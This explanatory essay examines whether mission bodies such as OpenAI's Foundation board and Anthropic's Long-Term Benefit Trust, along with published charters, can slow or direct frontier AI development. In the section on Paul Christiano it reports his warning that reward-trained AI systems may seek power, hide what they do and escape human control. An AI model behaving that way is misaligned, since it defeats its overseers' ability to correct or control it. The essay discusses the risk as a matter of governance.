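# Whether governance bodies or charters can steer frontier AI development

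## The bodies that govern AI developers and the powers they can hold

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are two of the largest. Both give formal power over the company to people whom investors did not choose and whose job is to protect a public mission. These people are the directors of a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, at OpenAI and the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) at Anthropic. Both companies have also published commitments to restraint. Corporate governance, meaning who decides what in a company and who can replace those people, partly determines whether such bodies and documents can slow or redirect AI development while the companies compete.

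The founders justify these arrangements on economic grounds. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company's public account of its trust, starts from externalities, the costs or benefits that a transaction brings to people who never agreed to it. Customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over price and terms, but the general public cannot. Anthropic expects AI to affect the public on an unusual scale, while law and custom have not caught up with the technology.

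### The ordinary company

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so Delaware law is the usual starting point. Shareholders elect a board of directors, which manages the company or oversees those who manage it. The board appoints the chief executive, who hires everyone else. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove any director, or the whole board, without giving a reason.

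Directors also owe legal duties to the company and its shareholders. *The Delaware Way*, a plain-language guide from the State of Delaware, describes a duty of loyalty, which means acting in good faith for the company's benefit rather than their own, and a duty of care, which means being properly informed before deciding. If directors meet both duties, courts apply the "business judgment rule" and do not second-guess the decision, even if it turns out badly.

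Suppose a developer's testers find that its finished new model can help an unskilled person break into computer networks, and a rival is about to release something similar. The board of an ordinary company may well postpone releasing the model. Its directors could reason that a scandal would cost shareholders more than a lost month of sales, and a court would probably not overrule that judgment. But shareholders who disagree can vote the directors out, and the directors often hold shares themselves. As Anthropic points out, by default only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so boards are under pressure to serve shareholders' financial interests.

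Shareholders sometimes press a company on public concerns but may make little progress. Meta's management resisted activist shareholders on children's safety for years before the company agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the matter, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

A share usually carries both a claim on profits and a vote, but a company can separate the two, so a shareholder's control can be much larger or smaller than its stake. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, a guide for small investors. The OpenAI Foundation owned 26% of OpenAI's for-profit company when the present structure took effect in October 2025, yet it appoints all of that company's directors, as OpenAI's *Our structure*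 sets out.

### How the other forms differ

A non-profit has no shareholders. It may earn money but may not pay out its surplus to the people who control it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that a non-profit's directors owe their duties to the organisation's purpose, and that usually only fellow directors or the state's attorney general can sue to enforce those duties. In the example above, if the directors of a non-profit held the model back, no shareholder could vote them out. But a non-profit also cannot sell shares to raise money, and frontier models are expensive to train.

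A non-profit can get round the problem by controlling a business that can sell shares. The legal scholars Eldar and Orberg define such control as decisive influence over a for-profit subsidiary, typically through a majority of the votes or the power to appoint the board. Foundations control Novo Nordisk, Ikea, Carlsberg and Rolex, and OpenAI has a version of this structure.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with shareholders. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires its directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its founding document. Their duties in a sale can therefore differ from those of an ordinary company's directors. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026)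 reports that in July 2026 a Delaware judge declined to hold PBC directors to the usual standard of getting shareholders the highest price.

The public benefit corporation (PBC) form changes less about the decision to release a model than its name suggests. An ordinary board already has wide latitude under the business judgment rule, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites scholars who doubt that the PBC form adds much to it. Unless a PBC makes further arrangements, its shareholders still elect the directors. Anthropic says it went beyond the PBC form because the form permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to anyone for doing so.

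The LTBT is meant to supply that missing accountability. It is a "purpose trust", whose trustees must serve a stated aim, here the same as Anthropic's, rather than manage property for named beneficiaries as in a typical trust. The trust holds a special class of shares that have almost no financial value but carry the right to elect certain directors. Delaware law allows a class of shares to elect its own directors, and only the holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause. If the trustees choose most of the board, most of the directors in the example have less to fear from angry investors.

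Other shareholders may nevertheless keep an investor override, a rule that lets a large enough majority of shareholders change a trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped to draft the design of Anthropic's trust as outside lawyers, describe such a rule in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

A board committee is a group of directors to whom the board delegates part of its work. In Delaware, a committee can exercise nearly all of the board's powers to run the company, but only those that the board's resolution or the company's bylaws grant it. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the Foundation's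 board rather than the for-profit company's, but its work covers both organisations.

"Governing body" here means a board, committee, trust or foundation with formal power over a company's decisions or its directors. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) uses a narrower term, "self-appointed mission guardians". A mission guardian is a person whom investors did not choose and who may put the company's mission above investors' profit. The trustees of the LTBT and the directors of the OpenAI Foundation are mission guardians, but the directors of an ordinary company are not, even if they are public-spirited.

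### Two meanings of "charter"

To lawyers, a corporation's "charter" is its certificate of incorporation, the document that creates the corporation and sets its basic rules, including which shares carry which votes. Anthropic meant this document when it wrote that it had amended its "corporate charter" to create the trust's shares. Those special shares have force because the certificate provides for them.

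OpenAI's 2018 Charter, by contrast, is a published statement of mission and commitments. A company can publish such a statement without changing anyone's voting rights. From here on, "charter" means this kind of statement, and the legal document keeps its formal name. The two can overlap, since a company may also write its mission into its certificate, but calling a document a "charter" does not by itself make its promises legally binding.

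### Four powers

A governing body's label is a fairly poor guide to its powers. Four matter most, and a body may hold one of them without the others.

**Appointing and removing people.** Removal power here means the power to appoint and dismiss directors and, through them, the chief executive. Anthropic announced that the LTBT had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, to Anthropic's board. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Anthropic's prospectus gives the trust power over a majority of the directors but no direct right to dismiss the chief executive.

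**Stopping an activity.** Stop authority is the power to halt a training run, a release or the use of a model. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that OpenAI's SSC can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plan, also lists the power to halt a release among the non-profit's powers. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group has a weaker, advisory role. It assesses risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or a designee decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

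**Approving money or changes of structure.** In 2025 OpenAI's non-profit board voted unanimously for the terms on which the for-profit business became a public benefit corporation. The plan could not have gone ahead in the same form if the directors had refused. A right to advance notice is much weaker than a vote. Anthropic's trustees receive advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the company, which gives them time to object but does not by itself let them block those actions.

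**Seeing and publishing information.** Anthropic's trustees may request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, but the company can withhold some of it, for instance to protect customers' confidential information. A Delaware public benefit corporation must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, but it need not publish the report unless its certificate or bylaws require it to. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks it is hard to judge how well such companies are governed because they have to disclose so little.

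These powers work at different speeds. If the model that can help people break into networks were three days from launch, a committee with stop authority could block the release. Trustees with removal power would have to persuade or replace the directors, who would then have to instruct the chief executive or find another. Removal power may be too blunt to use in those three days, but over several years it may well be the stronger power, because it shapes who makes every decision, including those no committee sees. Neither power helps much unless someone has told its holders what the testers found.

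### Slowing and directing

Slowing development means delaying more capable models or preventing them altogether, as when a company pauses a training run or postpones a release. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its mission could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities.

Directing development means changing what a company builds, how carefully it builds it, or who may use the result. For example, the company may assign more researchers to safety or spend more on protecting a model from theft. Anthropic's own example of its trust's purpose fits mostly in this category. The trust can ensure that the company's leaders have reason to test future models for catastrophic risks and secure them against hostile states, instead of prioritizing being first to market above everything else.

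Restricted release is another form of directing. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a conference presentation, describes the case of AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of biological molecules. Alphabet, Google's parent company, consulted more than 50 outside experts and then let scientists use the model through a server it controlled, without making the model openly available for download. Alphabet has no mission guardians, so the case shows that a company can restrict a release without them.

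Slowing development and directing it overlap, since a thorough safety test takes time and a restricted release is a delay for everyone left out. Still, they make different demands on a governing body. A company that slows down may lose customers to a rival, while one that spends more on security may lose little, and Anthropic maintains that safety and commercial success often support each other. Stop authority is also better suited to slowing than to directing, because refusing approval doesn't get a researcher hired or a test designed, although a committee that can attach conditions to its approval can go some way towards both. No legal form settles which way a company should go. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* makes this point about PBCs, trusts and non-profit parents, which all give certain people discretion and leave open how they use it.

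### Which developers have such a body, and where opinions part

Among the large American developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic have a mission body of this kind. xAI was a Nevada PBC for about a year, in 2023 and 2024, before returning to the standard corporate form. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are ordinary public companies. Some have substantial internal review processes, such as Microsoft's reviews of sensitive uses of AI, but the staff who run them report through management.

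Opinions on the value of mission bodies fall roughly into three groups. Morley and colleagues make the designers' case that a well-designed body can hold a company to its mission while investors still earn a profit, though even they call the LTBT a modest experiment. Sceptics argue that such bodies will either give way to people who want profit, as *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* predicts, or use their power in ways that damage both the investors and the mission, as Fried and Reiter stress. Others doubt that an effective body at one company would achieve much, because "unguarded" rivals will take up whatever profitable work the guarded company gives up, as Fried and Reiter also argue.

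The disagreement turns on five questions:

- What can the bodies legally do, and can investors take those powers away?
- Who, if anyone, can enforce a charter when a company departs from it?
- Can a body survive a fight with investors and staff, given that OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 and had him back within days?
- Do the people who hold these powers use them?
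- If one company does hold back, do its rivals slow down too, or do they take its place?

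## The case that a well-designed body can steer a company

A customer of Claude can tell within a day whether it writes good software, but no one outside Anthropic can easily tell whether the staff spent enough time testing the model for dangerous abilities, or how well they protect it from theft. A developer that skimps on this work can make the same promises as one that does it properly. Supporters of governing bodies want to make such promises believable by giving power over the company to people who would gain nothing from breaking them.

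### Hansmann's theory of non-profits

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann described a similar problem in 1980, when he tried to explain why non-profits exist. Someone who pays a relief charity to feed people in another country never sees the meals. If the charity had owners who could keep whatever it didn't spend, they would profit by sending less food. Hansmann called this "contract failure", because an agreement protects buyers or donors poorly when they cannot check what they paid for. A non-profit is barred from paying out its surplus, so its managers have less to gain from cheating and donors have more reason to trust them.

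Unlike donors, most people whom an AI model might harm have neither given the developer money nor bought anything from it. Because of contract failure, these outsiders cannot trust a promise of safety. They also cannot bargain for a better one, which Anthropic explains with its argument from externalities.

Neither company could apply Hansmann's remedy to its whole business, because both raise money from investors who expect a return. Anthropic applies it only to the trustees who choose most of its directors. Investors can earn profits, but the trustees have no share in them. Morley and colleagues note that these trustees appoint their successors much as the directors of a non-profit hospital do.

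Legal scholars dispute the theory. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, accepts contract failure as part of the explanation for charities that live on donations, but not for non-profits that serve their own customers. This objection barely weakens the argument about AI, because the public is more like a donor than a customer in that it depends on work it cannot see. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) is a more serious challenge. It finds that non-profits are not generally more trustworthy than ordinary firms, and that it is a mistake to compare what managers of the two would gain by cheating. A manager who gains little by cheating might also lose little by it. A trustee without shares gains no money from a rushed launch, but also loses none by failing to read the test results.

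### From permission to a reason

The designers' argument for the LTBT begins with the fact that the PBC form does not require directors to put safety above profit. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in May 2024 that the form gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate". He said it makes it harder for shareholders to sue directors who put safety above profit, but he knew of no way for the public to sue directors who don't.

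Israel also described the decision that worried the founders, which was how long to test a model before releasing it. A company earns more the sooner it has the best model on the market, but its researchers can be more confident that a model is safe the longer they test it. The law lets PBC directors choose the longer test, but as long as they answer only to shareholders, they have more reason to choose the shorter one.

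Anthropic therefore changed who elects its directors. It calls the trust "a different kind of stockholder", one that can replace directors as other stockholders can but does not seek a higher share price. The company wants the trustees involved in extreme events, when a decision might affect people far beyond the company, rather than in everyday decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. Even then, it expects the board rather than the trust to make the decisions.

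Morley and colleagues report that Anthropic's founders believe it can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. The designers therefore do not see the structure as holding back the business. If the founders are right, the trustees would rarely have to choose between profit and the mission. But Anthropic warns in its draft prospectus, according to The Straits Times, that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests even in the long term. The warning may help the trustees a little, since investors who bought shares after reading it cannot easily say that a costly delay surprised them.

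### What a financial stake does to a decision

Suppose a director owns $20 million of the company's stock, and testers ask for another two months with a new model. If the delay cuts the share price by 5%, the director loses $1 million by agreeing to it, while a trustee who owns no stock loses nothing. Even an honest director may find the testers' evidence less convincing than the trustee does.

The sums at Anthropic are much larger. Each of its seven co-founders held about 241 million to 245 million shares on 30 September 2026, according to figures Financial Express took from the prospectus. A one-dollar fall in the share price would therefore cost Dario Amodei, the chief executive, about $245 million on paper. The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, so he would personally bear about $49 million of that loss. But the pledge doesn't make him indifferent to the price,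 because the causes he plans to support would bear the rest.

Trustees with no financial stake in the company have one less reason to hurry. That does not make them knowledgeable or diligent, and they still have other interests, such as their reputations and their friendships with the people they oversee. The trustees also have other work. The first five included the head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and the heads of two international health and development charities.

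### How a removal power works without being used

Shareholders of ordinary companies seldom dismiss a whole board, but directors pay attention to them because they know it could happen. The trust's designers hope it will influence directors in the same way.

Suppose the director in the earlier example, who holds $20 million of stock, values her seat at $2 million, counting the pay, standing and influence. Agreeing to the delay costs her $1 million. If she votes to launch, she keeps that money but risks her seat. Considering only her own interests, she should agree to the delay if she thinks the trustees are more than 50% likely to remove her for launching, because her expected loss from removal would then exceed $1 million. If she owned no stock, even a small chance of removal would be enough. A removal power is therefore much stronger when the directors, and not only the trustees, have little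 money at stake in the decision.

The effect can then spread to lower levels of the company. A chief executive who expects the board to insist on two more months of tests has little reason to propose an early launch. He may put the later date in the plan from the start, and a head of research who knows this may start the tests sooner. The trustees would then have influenced the launch without holding a vote or even learning that an earlier date was possible.

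This makes the argument hard to test. If a trust never removes anyone, outsiders can't tell whether it is so effective that it never needs to or so weak that nobody takes it into account.

Anthropic's assurances to investors are also in tension with the trust's role as a check on management. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients asked Israel whether the same could happen at Anthropic, and TIME reports that he told all of them it could not. Amodei said more cautiously that Anthropic's checks and balances made it much harder. Investors will find this reassuring, but a chief executive who believes it has less to fear from the trustees. The trust can both reassure investors and constrain the chief executive only if it can replace directors over months or years but cannot cause a crisis over a weekend. Such a trust would be better suited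 to a lasting disagreement about how the company treats safety than to a dispute about a launch next week.

### Why Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board

Paul Christiano knows the arrangements at both OpenAI and Anthropic first-hand. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he helped pioneer the training of models on human feedback, and later became one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's trust. He left the trust before taking a post at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. On 9 September 2026 he announced that he was joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee, the SSC. He also became a non-voting observer on the for-profit company's board, according to TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026).

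Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that he now saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term". He estimated the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, and described these numbers as subjective beliefs rather than the output of a model. Taken literally, they imply that the yearly risk rises to roughly 6% in the second and third years.

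Christiano argues that AI systems may do all the work of AI research within several months to several years, and that each improvement would then speed up the next. He thinks the field could make more algorithmic progress in the six months after that point than in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Developers also train their systems to obtain as much reward as possible, which could lead the systems to seek power and hide what they are doing. Christiano believes recent incidents have made this more than a theoretical worry. If developers build superintelligent systems without better methods of control, he expects people to lose control of them permanently, and most people could die.

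He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he believes doing so would take coordination within and between countries. But he thinks a single developer can do a great deal alone by strengthening its safety measures, slowing down where necessary, publishing evidence about risks and working towards shared standards. He joined because "if OpenAI rises to the occasion we could significantly reduce risk". He said his decision neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices, and asked the world to judge every developer by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

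It is somewhat encouraging for supporters of governing bodies that a specialist who has seen two of them up close, and who is frightened of what the companies are building, considers a seat on one worth his time. But we can't infer much from his decision about how likely the committee is to succeed. If the three-year risk is 15%, even a modest chance of lowering it to 14% would justify a few years' work, so he could reasonably have joined while expecting to lose most arguments.

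### What the view needs to be true

The body's members must know what is happening inside the company. Christiano's observer seat may help, since it lets him hear the for-profit board's discussions, though he cannot vote. Anthropic's trustees can request information, but they cannot ask about a test result they don't know exists, and the company may refuse a request if the effort would be clearly unreasonable relative to what the trust would gain. The designers tried to keep the trustees both close to the company and independent of it. For instance, trustees must consult the directors and the chief executive before appointing a new trustee. This closeness probably gives the trustees better information, but it also makes dismissing someone more awkward.

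The threat to use the power must also be credible. Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who co-wrote *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, doubts that OpenAI's current directors will use their power soon, though he thinks they are no more constrained than the 2023 directors were. He told Fortune (2026) that they are "probably not going to do anything crazy". Fortune notes that Altman selected the current board and that nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee. At Anthropic, the doubt concerns the investor override. *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an AI Lab Watch blog post, objects that Anthropic has never publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders dislike. The trust's terms were still undisclosed in October 2026, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article published in German by Bilanz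 as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). Directors have little reason to fear removal if they believe that investors would undo it.

Finally, the staff must accept the body's authority. A frontier developer depends on fairly few researchers, whom its rivals would gladly hire, so employees can defeat a decision by threatening to leave. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey in the *Harvard Law Review*, credits Altman's return in 2023 to Microsoft and an "irreplaceable labor force". Staff who joined for the mission might side with the body that protects it. But many also own shares, which gives them the same reason to resist a delay as the director with $20 million.

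### Whether a body will act

Even if all of this holds, the argument shows that a body can act and has less reason than an ordinary board not to, but not that it will act. The trustees' position has the same gap that the designers saw in the PBC form. The trustees have a legal duty to pursue the trust's purpose, but Morley and colleagues name only the company and sufficiently large, long-standing groups of its stockholders as able to enforce the trust. These parties are the most likely to object if the trustees do too much, and the public has no more of a remedy against trustees who do too little than it has against the directors.

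The last factor is the character of the people chosen. Anthropic's board spent a year searching for the first trustees, and some of them have since spoken well of the company. When Kanika Bahl, who runs the charity Evidence Action, left the trust, she said in a statement published by Anthropic that she had been impressed by how serious its leaders were about safety. This is weak evidence, because departing trustees rarely use a company's own announcement to criticise it. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, were more pessimistic. They applauded the private sector's sincere efforts, but wrote in *The Economist* that without outside oversight such self-regulation would be unenforceable under the pressure of immense profits.

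Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. An open clash would at least be visible. The designers hope for a quieter influence, in which companies change their plans because they expect the guardians to object. That would be hard to judge by Christiano's standard of behaviour that outsiders can verify, unless the companies published the plans they changed.

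## The case that such bodies are either overpowered or do harm

Critics of mission guardians doubt that good intentions and no financial stake are enough to make someone serve the mission well. Some think people who want profit will overpower the guardians, so the guardians need more support or the government must do part of their job. Fried and Reiter worry more about guardians whom nobody can remove, and would let investors dismiss them.

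### How a takeover can end a company's restraint

*Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) introduced the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to drop their social commitments over time. The two economists were responding to Milton Friedman, who thought companies should make money and leave most ethical causes to individuals and governments. They argue that many shareholders care about more than money, and that avoiding harm is often easier than repairing it. If a retailer's shareholders worry about mass shootings, for example, ending sales of high-capacity magazines may do more good than spending the profits on gun control. This makes it puzzling that companies with such shareholders still choose the harmful option.

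Hart and Zingales explain this with a takeover. Suppose a company is worth $90 a share if it restrains itself and $100 if it does not, and that the extra $10 comes with $20 of harm to outsiders. A shareholder who counts each dollar of harm to others as 80 cents of her own money would vote for restraint, because the harm counts as $16 to her, more than the $10 she would gain.

A bidder who cares only about money now offers $95 for any share. He announces that once he owns more than half of the company, he will force the remaining shareholders out at $92. If the shareholder expects the bid to fail, she sells at $95 because she can buy her share back at $90. If she expects it to succeed, she sells because $95 is more than $92. Her concern for outsiders hardly affects the choice, because her few shares almost certainly won't decide the outcome. If the chance that they will is one in 10,000, the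 $16 shrinks to less than a fifth of a cent. The other shareholders reason the same way, so the bidder gets a company that most of them would have voted to protect, and he makes at least $5 a share.

The threat of a takeover bid may be enough to end a company's restraint. Directors who fear losing their seats to such a bidder can abandon restraint first, which raises the share price and leaves the bidder nothing to gain. No one has a similar financial reason to buy an unrestrained company and restrain it, since a bidder would have to pay $100 for shares that would be worth $90 after the change.

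Hart and Zingales acknowledge that American law has since made this kind of takeover much harder. Delaware courts made it difficult to force out the remaining shareholders at a price well below the bid. Many companies also have a "poison pill", a defence that makes a hostile purchase ruinously expensive, so a bidder in effect has to win a shareholder vote first. Hart and Zingales think drift may continue because many directors mistakenly believe the law obliges them to maximise the share price.

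A very high bid can still leave directors little choice. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's offer for Twitter. He says the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk the wrong owner, because the offer was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to refuse.

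Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic looks vulnerable to a hostile takeover. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the for-profit company's directors regardless of who owns most of the shares, and Anthropic's co-founders hold just over half of the votes on general matters. A bidder could therefore buy most of the shares in either company and still not control it. If either company drifts from its mission, the cause will probably be something else.

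### Staff and suppliers who own shares

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) identifies another cause, "superstakeholders", its own term for employees or suppliers who provide something scarce and also have a large stake in future profits. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards from ordinary shareholders but gave shares to superstakeholders, who have far more leverage. It credits the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita with first applying the idea of amoral drift to AI companies, in 2023.

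Owning shares changes what an employee wants from the company. Suppose a risky strategy is equally likely to double the company's value or halve it. An employee on a fixed salary gains nothing if the value doubles and might be laid off if it halves, so she prefers caution. A colleague with $4 million in shares would gain $4 million or lose $2 million, an average gain of $1 million, so he has a reason to favour the risk.

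In 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board gave way within days once employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The employees had a lot of money at stake. A sale of their shares in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Skilled AI developers could also easily find other work, so they had less to fear than most employees if their threat failed. Microsoft was both an investor in OpenAI and its supplier of computing power, and Altman had said that OpenAI's work would be practically paralysed if Microsoft cut it off.

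The need for capital adds to the pressure. OpenAI began on donations, then sold stakes that capped investors' profits at up to 100 times their investment. When it announced plans in December 2024 to turn the business into a PBC, it argued that neither source could cover the cost of developing advanced AI. Investors can influence a company that will need more money even if they have no vote. Fried and Reiter cite the legal scholar Gad Weiss, who notes that venture capitalists who invest in stages can use the next payment to press a company to make safety a lower priority. Guardians who have the power to replace directors still cannot compel anyone to invest.

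According to the chapter, Anthropic is likely to face similar pressures, and its trustees' one-year terms present a difficulty. Short terms give trustees less time to become loyal to the managers they oversee. But research suggests that foundation-owned companies do well when the foundation's directors feel like owners, and a trustee elected for a year may not feel that way.

This is a plausible account of how guardians could lose, but there is little evidence for it. The chapter acknowledges that its account of what happened inside OpenAI is speculative. Employees might also have defended a popular chief executive even if they had owned no shares. The events of 2023 are better evidence that staff could defeat the board than that the board had gradually lost interest in its mission.

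The chapter considers two ways to change the incentives. The first is to give staff more shares, typically after three years, if the company meets safety goals, with an outside body such as the LTBT judging whether it has. But safety is hard to measure, and some harm might appear only long after staff had received the shares. The second is to borrow from investors who care about the mission, and use the cash to pay staff and suppliers who would otherwise want shares. The company would not have to repay one proposed kind of bond if it met its social goals. Another proposal is a cheap loan that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which would reduce everyone else's stake. Either would make drifting from the mission expensive for existing shareholders, but the chapter questions whether enough investors would buy such debt. It concludes that citizens who think AI is seriously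 dangerous should not leave the problem to private arrangements.

### Helen Toner on the limits of a board

In November 2026, Helen Toner spoke on The Verge's podcast Decoder about her vote, as an OpenAI director, to dismiss Altman. Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026) reports that she would vote the same way again. She added that people would be in a bad position if their hopes for the future depended on one trustworthy person, so she wants different structures and a say for more people with a wider range of views. She evidently still sees a point in putting checks on a chief executive, despite losing the fight over Altman.

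Toner's experience also suggests that a board can lack the information it needs to oversee a chief executive, a weakness that would remain even if no employee owned shares. In *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, an interview with the Swiss broadcaster SRF, she says she learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT, although she was on its board at the time. She says the board later dismissed Altman because it could no longer trust him and was not getting the information it needed to do its job. Toner has an obvious interest in defending her vote. But if she is right about the ChatGPT launch, the directors had no chance to question one of the chief executive's most important decisions beforehand, even though they had the power to replace him.

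Toner thinks the problem extends beyond OpenAI. In WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), a radio interview, she described the leading developers as "really locked in a race" and questioned whether the public could trust any of them to weigh risks properly with "a competitor breathing down their neck". She told SRF that hardly anyone currently controls these companies. She wants them to disclose what they do, how they make decisions and what risks they see, and to let independent auditors test their systems and check their claims.

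### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may do too little, but think most critics overlook the danger of guardians doing too much. They call guardians "agents without principals" because guardians act on behalf of humanity, which cannot dismiss them. Supporters of the LTBT see an advantage in trustees gaining nothing from a rushed launch, but Fried and Reiter point out that trustees also gain nothing from serving the mission well.

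A company could not easily fix this with a bonus, because nobody can measure "benefit to humanity" the way they can measure profit. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes the stated aims of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all refer to humanity in similar terms. One guardian could read such a mission as a reason to release a medical model quickly, and another as a reason to delay every powerful model. Investors who disagreed with either would struggle to prove the guardian wrong.

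The structure allows guardians to lose investors money while advancing the mission. Fried and Reiter use the term "double trouble" only when guardians harm investors and also achieve the opposite of what they wanted. They call this danger "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice-cream company. Its independent directors tried to end its sales in Israel but instead left its licensee there able to sell indefinitely. Their other example is OpenAI, where Altman's dismissal nearly wiped out the investors and, they argue, may have made the company less safe.

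A governance body could do harm even if its members are neither selfish nor foolish. Suppose a developer's trustees dismiss its chief executive for cutting a safety test short. If the best researchers leave with him and build the same model at a company without such a body, the trustees have lost the investors' money and their own influence over the model. They might have done more for safety by keeping him and insisting on a longer test next time.

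Fried and Reiter find only three companies where guardians can override investors and the mission conflicts sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They exclude Hershey and Novo Nordisk, whose controlling bodies have aims much closer to investors' interests, and Bosch and Patagonia, which have no outside investors of this kind. That leaves two failures from which to draw a general lesson, only one of them at an AI company. Ben & Jerry's directors settled their disputes with its owner, Unilever, in private for about two decades before the breakdown, so the arrangement was not unworkable from the start. Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

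### The argument for an investor override

Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's design to OpenAI's because its investor override, which they call a "kill switch", lets stockholders end the trust and remove the directors it appointed. They expect the override to deter trustees from drastic action, and investors can use it if it doesn't. They also think Anthropic's guardians have interests closer to those of investors, and less power over them, than OpenAI's do.

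Investors have no such override at OpenAI, and on safety and security matters the for-profit company's directors must ignore investors' interests. Fried and Reiter conclude that the 2025 restructuring did little to reduce the risk of another crisis. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Put Prophets Before Profits*, a *Wall Street Journal* article published before the companies' planned stock market listings, Fried (2026) warned investors that mission directors were a risk to them, "especially at OpenAI". He also thought it unclear whether such directors would help humanity.

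But a design that is safer for investors may not be better for the public. Fried and Reiter say they do not know whether fully protecting OpenAI's guardians from investors is good for society. They also concede that the override weakens Anthropic's trustees and makes the trustees more likely to do too little.

The size of this drawback depends on when investors would use the override. Suppose ending the trust would cost them $5 a share in damage to the company's reputation, departing staff and legal fees. They would put up with a delay that cost $2 a share, but would have good reason to end the trust over one that cost $20. The trustees could then insist on cheap precautions but not expensive ones. A delay is likely to be most expensive when a new model is far more capable than anything on the market, and such a model may also be the most dangerous. Investors would therefore be most tempted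 to end the trust in the kind of extreme event for which Anthropic created it.

Hart and Zingales's theory suggests a partial reply. The shareholder who sold to the bidder at $95 would have voted for restraint, because a voter has to think about what happens if her vote is decisive. An override that needs a large majority gives shareholders like her a chance to keep the trust. Hart and Zingales favour shareholder votes on company policy for this reason. The reply is weaker if most votes belong to funds and large technology companies. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that private start-ups raise money from wealthy individuals and institutions, only some of whom will accept a lower return for a social aim. A stock market listing could bring in more ordinary shareholders, but it could also change the terms of the override.

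### Should the law prescribe the board?

Fried and Reiter advise regulators not to count on companies to install guardians voluntarily, at least without an override that would greatly weaken the guardians. Other scholars want the law to prescribe how boards are structured. Fan and Nguyen propose a mandatory safety committee, and a piece in the *Brooklyn Law Review* proposes a company with two boards.

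A company could abolish a voluntary committee when investors lost patience, but not one required by law. If the requirement covered every developer, none could attract investors by doing without a committee. But the law would have to settle who chooses the members. If shareholders can vote members off the board, those members face the same pressure as any other director, even if the committee has formal authority to stop development.

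The law could split responsibility between two boards, one for safety and one for the business. This might protect guardians from dismissal while limiting the decisions they could disrupt. Ben & Jerry's tried a similar division. Its independent directors protected the "social mission" and "brand integrity", while Unilever controlled operations and finance. The two sides then fought over a licence to sell ice cream, which affected both the mission and the business. AI developers would face this difficulty constantly, because delaying a model is both a safety measure and a commercial loss.

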